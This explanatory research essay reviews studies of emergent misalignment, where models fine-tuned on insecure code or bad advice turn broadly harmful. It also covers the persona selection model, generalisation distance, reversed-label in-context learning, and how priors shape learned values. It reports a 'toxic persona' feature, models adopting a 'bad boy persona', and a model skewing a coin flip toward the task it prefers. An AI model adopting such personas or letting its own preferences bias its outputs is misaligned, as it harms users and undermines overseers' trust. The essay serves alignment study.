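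Good examples can cancel the effect of bad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. GPT-4o showed no broad misalignment with 300 bad health answers among 5,700 good ones (5%), and a mild form when 25% were bad. For insecure code, 75% was enough to cause broad misalignment. By contrast, 295 bad answers were plenty to cause it in Olmo 3 when the model saw nothing else. The two experiments differ in model and topic, but the contrast is large.

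Misalignment was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. Fewer than 150 secure examples removed almost all the broad misalignment. Retraining on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment is at least partly separate from the habit of writing insecure code.

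### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

One explanation is that a network learns to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to be harmful only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). To train a narrowly harmful model for comparison, they added a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Paulo and colleagues describe how, with this penalty, a model can learn to give bad advice in one area without becoming broadly misaligned.

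This shows that the network can represent the narrow rule. Ordinary training could produce that rule but does not, so the preference for the broad rule is an inductive bias.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Efficiency means how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the weights. If two changes explain the examples equally well and one is half the size, training in small steps will tend to reach the smaller one first. Stability means how little perturbing the weights raises the loss. A stable solution covers more of the possible weight settings, so noisy training is more likely to settle in it.

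A network may need to change less to learn a broad behaviour than a narrow one, because the broad behaviour has fewer parts. To give bad advice only about medicine, the network must learn both to give harmful answers and to limit them to medical questions. Training on medical questions alone never rewards learning that limit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without changing the training objective. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the updates rose and fell during training. They searched for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the training data better also stayed more aligned. On 320 test questions, the largest alignment gap in such a pair was about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the more harmful the model became elsewhere. Varying the learning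 schedule did not find a narrow solution, although the penalty can produce one.

Adding a penalty doesn't fully solve the problem either. Paulo and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of constraining training, including this penalty and adding harmless data, and that none prevented the broad behaviour while fully preserving the narrow one.

The broad solution may be easy to learn because of pretraining or because of something more basic, such as the design of the network. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in four areas, and it too became misaligned in many of them. A demonstration contains hundreds of words from which a model could pick up a malicious tone, whereas a reward is a single number. Since so little information was enough, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a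 representation of general misalignment, which training only had to find.

### What kind of assistant would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an account of that representation. In this account, the assistant is one of many personas that a network can simulate after pretraining, and post-training refines the network's picture of it. Each training example is therefore evidence about the assistant's personality. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and would also give bad answers to other questions.

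Marks and colleagues state the update rule in words. When training makes the answer y to a prompt x more probable, it strengthens the hypotheses that predicted y and weakens those that predicted something else. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule with characters as the hypotheses:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

As in Xie and colleagues' account of prompts, pretraining supplies the hypotheses and their prior probabilities. It also supplies P(y | x, character), which is what the network has learned about how each kind of character behaves, and each character's traits come as a set.

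The rule can explain the effect of mixing good and bad examples in the training data. Suppose a malicious adviser gives wrong health advice half the time and a well-meaning one 1% of the time. A wrong answer then favours malice by 50 to 1, and a right answer favours good intentions by about 2 to 1, so one wrong answer offsets nearly six right ones. Malice becomes the better explanation once more than about 15% of the answers are wrong. Well-meaning programmers write insecure code more often than well-meaning advisers give wrong health advice. If they do so 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 27%. Wang and colleagues observed misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong but not when 5% was, and code needed a larger share of bad examples. The probabilities here are invented, so this shows only that the rule can fit the pattern.

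Taken literally, the rule wrongly predicts how many examples it takes to reverse the change. With the same numbers, it implies that offsetting 6,000 insecure answers would take more than 16,000 secure ones, but GPT-4o needed fewer than 150. A network evidently does not add up all the evidence it has seen. Later examples seem to count for more, or else the original assistant remains easy to bring back. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also found that aligned examples of almost any kind restored misaligned models. They suggest that extensive safety training makes it easier for models to recover than to go wrong.

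The best evidence for the character explanation comes from inside the network. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on activity recorded while GPT-4o processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then took the thousand features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Of the ten that stood out, the strongest responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones.

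Several of the other features concern sarcasm. They were more active in models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, than in models trained on subtle errors. The models trained on cartoonish advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers. We would expect this on the persona account, because absurd advice is better evidence of a joker than of a villain. Some of the reasoning models named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

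Marks and colleagues also cite harmless cases. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may then claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. The general account that training favors easy solutions explains little about such a case unless it also explains why this solution is the easy one.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, does not claim that characters explain everything. It says that post-training might give a model goals that belong to no character, and that the account may fit less well as post-training grows. In the longer post, Marks and colleagues also reject the strictest version of their view, in which a fine-tuned model still purely predicts text and has only updated its picture of the author. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide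 which of two tasks the assistant got. It gave 88% probability to the side that led to the task it prefers and 1% to the other. The assistant's preferences should not affect the user's coin, and the underlying base model mostly gave each side about 50%.

The account is also better at explaining results than predicting them. Insecure code could be the work of a malicious programmer, a careless one or a teacher preparing an exercise. Unless someone measures how probable each character is for a given network, almost any result can be attributed to some character.

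### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as a question becomes less similar to the training data. They reject explanations based on characters.

They tested six instruction-tuned models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, in 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training prompts and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each prompt. The average of these recordings is the centre of the training data. They did the same for 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and calculated

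distance = 1 − cosine similarity to the centre.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm from 0 to 100. The closer a question had been to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same questions before fine-tuning.

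That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the result from the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, so some of the correlation may arise because such questions leave more room for harmful answers.

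In their next experiment, they kept the content but changed the format, rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. Data in the form of advice, which is more like the test questions, caused much more misalignment. On average, changing the format cut the effect by 52.5%.

Results from Olmo also challenge the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction of misalignment. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. These results would be surprising if both datasets had selected the same malicious persona.

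Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two ways of using a prompt to make a model act badly. The table shows how harm correlated with distance from the insecure code on a broader set of user questions.

| Cause of the harmful answers | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | 28 |
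| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | 50 |
| Eight harmful answers in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | 17 |

Only fine-tuning produced the same pattern in every model. Li and colleagues conclude from this that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona, but the comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The prompted models had never seen the insecure code, so there was no reason to expect their harmfulness to fade with distance from it. A fairer test would measure distance from the eight examples in the prompt. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas training examples are evidence about how the assistant behaves in similar situations. The results do rule out a character that takes over completely and behaves the same everywhere, but Marks and colleagues describe a revised distribution over hypotheses, which could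 shift with the context.

### Does distance replace the prior?

Li and colleagues measured distance before fine-tuning, in the representations that earlier training had produced. If those representations predict how the examples will generalise, the prior still exists, but as a similarity between prompts instead of a probability for each character.

A short calculation shows why such a similarity is a prior. Let f(x) be the model's log-odds of giving a harmful answer to prompt x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of how strongly f(x) responds to each weight. A small training step on the examples x₁, x₂ and so on moves the weights along the gradients ∇f(xᵢ), so that to a first approximation

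change in f(x) = η Σ eᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with k(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Here η is the size of the step and eᵢ measures how far the model still is from the answer in example i. The examples determine eᵢ, but k depends only on the network as it was before the step. If k is large between a question about loneliness and a request for code, training on the code will change the answer about loneliness. In Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, a function like k is the prior, because it specifies how strongly two answers are assumed to vary together before any data are seen. In a real network k changes during training, and Li and colleagues compared activity rather than gradients, so their distance is only a rough stand-in for k.

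This form of the prior also explains how two networks, like the two versions of Olmo 2, can behave alike before training and differently afterwards, because they can have the same f but different k.

Distance predicts which answers will change, but not what they will change into. Wang and colleagues' correct advice used the same questions as the wrong advice, at the same distance from every test, but caused no misalignment. The content of the training answers must therefore determine how the model's other answers change. For bad medical advice, the direction of that change may be obvious. But insecure code contains no threats, and a model that generalised only from its surface features would give answers that look like code or contain technical mistakes. To get from security flaws to contempt for humanity, a model must associate the two, and it probably learned that association from human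 writing about people with bad intentions.

The two accounts can therefore both be partly right, with characters determining what changes and similarity limiting how far the change spreads. Neither explains one of Li and colleagues' own findings. They added a few random tokens to the end of eight test questions, which leaves the meaning intact, and the average harm score for the same question varied by 50 to 75 points. Distance did not predict these changes, and a stable character should not depend on a few random tokens. A direction fitted to earlier harm scores predicted the changes moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

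### Measuring and changing the prior

In most of this work, researchers infer the prior from what happens after training. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer it before fine-tuning. They ran the base model and the instruction-tuned model on the test questions, reduced the internal activity to 150 numbers per question, and fitted a simple formula to predict how harmless each answer would be after fine-tuning. The formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness on questions left out of the fitting, and it worked with activity from either model.

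Some of this may have nothing to do with the model's values. A question about explosives is more likely to draw a harmful answer than a question about grammar, and any good representation of the text would reflect that. Askin and colleagues found that a judge given only the questions could predict which ones would draw more misaligned answers. Activity from an unrelated model would be a useful control, and Zhang and colleagues list a similar comparison, with a base model from another family, as future work. They also note that the prior alone cannot determine the scores, because different training data produced different scores for the same questions.

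A stronger test is to change pretraining and see whether the effects of fine-tuning spread differently. This is expensive with real language, so Askin and colleagues built an artificial world. Its prompts are random walks through a set of hidden "steps", which the network receives only as varying strings of tokens. Each prompt belongs to one of ten domains, which stand in for topics, and asks for one of 12 tasks. Every task has two sensible answers, such as the last step of the walk and the first step. The researchers call one answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither is better in itself.

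In one experiment, researchers pretrained a small network from scratch on a mixture of aligned and misaligned answers, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer to one task in one domain. They then measured how often it gave the misaligned answer in other domains. Across versions of the experiment, the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data ranged from 32.5% to 100%.

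Exposure in pretraining made almost no difference on the easiest task, where misaligned answers in other domains rose by 15% to 18% in every condition. On the hardest task, the rise in other domains roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. The network also learned the misaligned answer better in the domain it was trained on, but that does not account for the whole increase, because the rise in other domains also grew from 20% to 37% of the effect in the trained domain. The effect of exposure thus survived the alignment training that followed and reappeared after narrow fine-tuning, at least where the network had learned the task poorly.

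The artificial world contains no people, so the network cannot have inferred a character, and some broad generalisation evidently doesn't require one. But the spread measured here is fairly modest, from one domain to another within the same task, and includes nothing like the jump from code to violence. In tests with real language, Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers covering three topics and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. This fits the effect of format that Li and colleagues found, so a developer who checks only other topics may not find the limits of the change.

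Prompts allow the opposite test, in which the network and its prior stay fixed and only the meaning of the examples changes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice and then asked it 64 other questions. The same advice appeared, word for word, either as the assistant's earlier answers or as extracts from documents. The rate of broadly misaligned replies was below 1% with the documents and 30 to 32 percentage points higher with the earlier answers.

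The effect depended on how the prompt framed the advice, not on its format. Advice laid out as questions and answers had no effect when a label called it a set of bad examples. When the prompt asked the model to continue in the style of the documents, the misalignment rate for financial advice rose from 0% to 68%. The same request with harmless documents produced no misalignment. In the formula for personas in prompts, b stays the same in all these cases, and the framing changes γ, the strength of the evidence. Reckless advice in a document is evidence about its writer, while the same advice in the assistant's own voice is evidence about the assistant. Liu and colleagues point out that plain instruction-following would lead to much the same results, since a model that continues a harmful pattern on request will produce harm.

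Models differed in what they treated as evidence about themselves. When the prompt asked for a continuation, Gemini followed harmful financial advice whether it came from the assistant's earlier turns or from a software tool. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the advice came from the assistant's turns and less than 2% when it came from the tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. These three models may have priors too firm for eight examples to move, or they may give such examples little weight. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

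## Do more capable or more sample-efficient learners lean more on their priors?

As models become more capable, they may start with stronger priors and also learn more from each example. These changes have opposite effects on how much the prior matters, so an experiment has to separate them. Most of the evidence comes from prompts whose examples contradict the ordinary meanings of words.

### Examples that reverse the labels

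Suppose a prompt labels glowing film reviews "negative" and scathing ones "positive", then asks for the label of another glowing review. A model that relies on what the words mean answers "positive", while one that follows the examples answers "negative". Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave this test to five families of models, with 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a score well below 50% means the model followed the reversed labels.

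The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% with reversed ones, while small models mostly stayed near or above 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override the meanings they learned in pretraining. But size may not be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also received further training. Google's PaLM models allow a better comparison because they differ only in size, and their accuracy fell to as little as 31%.

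The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM behaved differently. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat its base model by 9.6 percentage points. With reversed labels, no tuned model fell below chance. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning from examples when the labels had no meaning of their own, but less responsive to examples that contradicted a label's meaning. By one measure, the models became more sample-efficient while also relying more on their prior.

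A model can become better at learning from examples without leaning more on its priors. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that a model can solve them only by using the examples in the prompt. After this training, models of every size followed reversed labels much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did, even though the training included no reversed labels.

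Later experiments suggest that small models can learn reversed labels but need more examples to do so. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn reversed labels from a few examples. But after eight such examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed label to about 52% of film reviews. A single example lowered its accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, so the effect was still growing as examples were added.

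In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues extended the reversed-label test to much longer prompts, using sentences from financial news. Bigelow and colleagues adopted this version and found that reversed labels took far more examples to learn than personas did, though the formula Bigelow's group had developed still predicted the switch, with a correlation of 0.96. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with little more than a billion parameters also learned reversed labels on some tasks, even though their designs differed partly or wholly from the transformer, the standard design for language models.

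How a model receives the examples matters too. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning did significantly better. Fine-tuning on examples may therefore override a prior that the same kind of examples in a prompt could not.

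### Both pulls grow with size

Reversed labels show whether a model follows the examples or the labels' usual meanings, but not how strong each influence is. A model could follow the examples more because it learns more from them or because the usual meanings affect it less. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) separated these possibilities in the Qwen3 base models. Each prompt contained twelve short labelled sentences and came in two versions, one with ordinary labels such as "animal" and "food" and one with the labels exchanged.

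With ordinary labels, the examples and the word meanings favour the same answer. With exchanged labels, they favour opposite answers. If R is the pull of the examples and P the pull of meaning, both in log-odds, then

ordinary labels: log-odds of the demonstrated answer = R + P,

exchanged labels: log-odds of the demonstrated answer = R − P.

R is half the sum of the two results, and P is half their difference. The last column of the table shows the average log-odds with exchanged labels, converted to a probability.

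| Model size | Pull of the examples (R) | Pull of word meaning (P) | Probability of following exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 49% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 53% |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 59% |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 74% |

The meanings and the examples both gained influence, but the influence of the examples grew faster. If every example added the same amount, the two would balance after about twelve examples in the smallest model and about nine in the largest. These estimates are rough because each additional example usually adds less, and the twelve examples may also change how much influence the meanings have.

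Gao and Gao also traced the calculation inside the network. One group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, finds examples similar to the new sentence and copies their labels. Another group works against the answer that the word meanings favour. Both groups exist even in the smallest model and become stronger with size, so in these models the ability to override a meaning does not depend on a part that only large networks have.

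Instruction tuning barely changed the balance between the two pulls. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it increased both by a factor of about 2.5, raising R to 7.30 and P to 6.75. In PaLM, by contrast, tuning shifted the balance towards the prior, and Sorensen and colleagues found that it reduced steerability on other tasks. The effect evidently depends on how the model is tuned and what behaviour the examples demonstrate.

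A model that follows its examples very closely will also follow bad examples from a careless or malicious teacher. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that four models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to nonsense labels from the prompt, even though activity in their middle layers contained the correct answer. The effect was largest in the biggest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters.

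Labels are also a poor substitute for values, because a model can learn to call a good review "negative" without judging the film any differently. *CLASH* (2025) tests values more directly, using high-stakes dilemmas in which two values conflict. Larger models were significantly easier to steer overall, while smaller ones were more often easy to steer towards one value but not the other. The larger Llama that adopted personas after only a few examples fits the same pattern. This evidence covers models of up to about 120 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

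### Why inherited values can grow as well

The comparison of Llama and Gemma by Christian and colleagues seems to point the other way. Before anyone gave them examples, larger models from the two families mostly differed more in what they called the greatest thing ever. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairs of models. When either model in a pair was held fixed, the gap grew with the size of the other, with a single exception when the Gemma model was fixed.

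Part of this trend could come from larger models being more confident. Suppose a small Llama answers "Freedom" 60% of the time and "Love" 40%, and a small Gemma does the reverse. By Christian and colleagues' score, the gap is 0.41. If two larger models have the same favourites but twice the log-odds, they choose their favourite 69% of the time, and the gap doubles to 0.81 even though neither has acquired a new preference. The trend also comes from asking instruction-tuned models one question, and their post-training may have differed with size.

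The two findings are compatible, because the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" measures the prior before any evidence, while reversed labels test whether evidence can outweigh the prior. In the persona formula, the number of examples needed to switch depends on the ratio of b to γ, so it can fall while both grow. This happened in the Qwen3 models, where the pull of meaning grew by a factor of 2.6 and the pull of the examples by a factor of 3.6. Measuring only the pull of meaning would therefore suggest that larger models lean more on their priors, while measuring only the answers to reversed labels would suggest the opposite.

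How much a more capable model leans on its prior about values depends on the feedback it gets. Without feedback about freedom and love, a larger model will express its inherited preference more firmly. Given clear examples of the opposite preference, it may well switch sooner than a small one. When the examples are ambiguous, as in most ordinary preference data, the prior determines which preference the model learns, however well it learns. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained were all small, so their results do not show whether the inherited gap would also last longer in large ones.

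### Installing a prior on purpose

Researchers can also make a network more sample-efficient by giving it a prior that suits the task. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One rule allows any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A Bayesian program can learn many of these rules from a few strings because its prior favours rules with short descriptions.

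To transfer this preference, McCoy and Griffiths drew a language at random from the program's prior and trained a copy of a neural network on some strings from that language. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that future copies would do better. After 25,000 rounds, the network's starting weights suited the kinds of language to which the program assigned high probability. The network could then learn formal patterns from a few examples. It also learned aspects of English syntax from ordinary text and outperformed a standard network on recursion, in which phrases contain other phrases of the same kind.

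*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's method installs a prior at all. Well and colleagues argue that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses that stays in the training objective and keeps restraining the learner, whereas good starting weights only place the network near a solution. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network fitted its training strings better but did worse on new ones.

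They also question the original test, which looked only at the 25 most common strings in a language. For the rule about a's and b's, the network got a perfect score on that test after training on 1,000 strings. But it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 a's, and training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule for strings of any length.

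The dispute is partly about what "prior" means. In a broader sense, starting weights can carry a prior, and these weights clearly changed what the network learned from few strings. But Well and colleagues are right that such a prior need not last, because further training on the same strings can gradually remove it.

Conflicting examples can also undo values that developers install through midtraining. So a learner that is efficient because of an installed prior relies on that prior, at least until training removes it. By contrast, the models that practised drawing conclusions from travellers' choices became more efficient and less dependent on their prior.

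### Efficient learners without vast human text

The language models discussed so far got most of their prior from enormous amounts of human writing. Some researchers expect future systems to learn quickly with less human writing, through a better learning algorithm or from their own experience. Would such systems have weaker priors about values, or just different ones?

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Safe Superintelligence co-founder Ilya Sutskever argues that human efficiency in learning subjects such as mathematics and programming is "probably not so much a complicated prior" as a better way of learning. He accepts that evolution may have given people a strong prior for vision and movement, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

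Sutskever suggests that the fragility of AI systems' learning of human values may be another case of unreliable generalisation. If so, a system that generalised as well as people do might learn values from much less teaching and apply them more reliably in new situations. However, he poses this as a question and says that it is "still unanswerable".

Steven Byrnes complicates this hope in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He argues that Bayesian inference is limited by the hypotheses available to the learner, and that a longer prompt will not supply a missing one. If a language model did keep learning indefinitely, he thinks the ability would come from the program that gathers new data and updates the weights, not from having imitated human text.

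Gao and Gao's experiments illustrate the limit on hypotheses. Their model could not learn rules that depended on information it did not represent in an easily readable form, such as the third letter of a word, however many examples they added to the prompt. When they wrote this information into the network's activity by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

This suggests an argument about values that goes beyond what Byrnes says there. A system that learned mainly from experience would get its first expectations from its reward, its design and its early surroundings. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned from collisions and deliveries, and its owner tries to teach it to be considerate by showing approval whenever it lets a worker pass. The robot might learn to avoid delays, to keep a certain distance from moving objects or to care about the worker's convenience. A system trained on human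 writing would be familiar with the last of these ideas, but the robot might not be. It would lack the villains that language models pick up from fiction, but it may also lack the concept of consideration that its owner wanted to teach.

Even a learner's trust in its teachers would depend on its training. Gao and Gao trained small networks from scratch on an artificial labelling task, so the networks had no knowledge of language. In most versions of the task, they followed the examples whether or not any labels were repeated. They learned to treat repeated labels as a sign of reliable examples only when training penalized them for relying on examples without repeated labels.

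Sutskever's own remarks also give some reason to doubt that better learning alone would be enough. He believes evolution built in social desires, such as caring about one's standing with others, though he finds it mysterious how. If he is right, people may learn mathematics quickly through a good general method but learn social values quickly partly because of a prior. A system with only the general method would then lack part of what makes children easy to teach.

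He also suggests how concern for others might arise without human text. He thinks humans feel empathy because we model other people with the same circuits we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient arrangement. An efficient learner that was itself sentient might arrive at something similar. This would be an inductive bias from the learner's design. The idea is speculative, and the ability to model other people's feelings is useful for manipulation as well as for kindness.

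Better generalisation seems most likely to help with finding out what people want. An efficient learner could study its teachers, ask them good questions and learn more from each answer. But better generalisation helps it adopt their values only if something in its reward or design already makes it act on what it learns.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give the same feedback to learners that differ in sample efficiency and swap their priors. Researchers could midtrain two copies of one base model, one on documents that favour frankness and one on documents that favour tact. The documents should match in length, style and quality. Dierking and colleagues used a similar pairing. For each of six cultural dimensions, they trained one copy of each network towards each end and averaged the results. This prevents a value that is easier to learn from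 distorting the comparison.

The researchers would make three learners from each copy. The first would stay unchanged. The second would practise learning from examples on unrelated tasks, for instance with arbitrary labels or by imitating a Bayesian assistant. The third would receive many more documents favouring the value it already had. To check which learners are more sample-efficient, the researchers would need tasks on which neither frankness nor tact helps.

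All the learners would then receive the same feedback. Some runs would use no examples, some would use comments that are equally frank and tactful, and some would use 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 comments that clearly favour one value. Half of these last runs should favour frankness and half tact. To weaken the evidence without changing the number of examples, researchers could also reverse some of the verdicts, as Dierking and colleagues did with 25% or 45% of their preference labels. The final test would use free-form answers in areas of life that neither the documents nor the feedback had covered.

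The most useful way to measure the swap's effect would be to count how many examples the copy with the unfavourable prior needs to reach the point where the other copy started. The table shows what Bayes' rule predicts in an invented case. The ordinary learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the value in one copy and 4 to 1 against it in the other, and each example doubles the odds in the value's favour. For the learner with stronger evidence, each example multiplies those odds by four. The learner with a stronger prior starts at 16 to 1 for or against.

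| Learner | Examples to reach 97% with a favourable prior | Examples to reach 97% with an unfavourable prior | Examples the swap is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Stronger evidence | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stronger prior | 1 | 9 | 8 |

A test with only the favourable prior would rank the learner with the stronger prior as more efficient, even though that learner depends more on its prior. The difference in log-odds between the copies would be less informative, because under Bayes' rule it stays the same however many examples both receive.

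The runs with ambiguous comments would test the hope that better generalisation makes values easier to teach. If priors decide such cases, the frank and tactful copies should keep different values however sample-efficient they are. If the more efficient copies converged on the same value, some shared inductive bias must have overridden the documents, and developers would still have to find out whether that value is the one they want.

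Earlier experiments contain most of what is needed to test this. Baines and colleagues swapped the prior but did not vary how well the copies learned from examples in general. Qiu and colleagues varied that, but only for consumer tastes. Christian and colleagues did not separate the effect of inherited values from differences in how their networks learn.

Practice at learning from examples might change a model's values, so the researchers would have to measure them again before giving any feedback. Two copies can give similar answers and still respond differently to training, so repeated runs are essential. Researchers could not use model size as a proxy for sample efficiency, because size changes both the prior and the response to evidence. Documents would not work for learners with little human text, but researchers could adapt McCoy and Griffiths' method and train small networks in artificial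 worlds whose inhabitants mostly want one thing or mostly want another.
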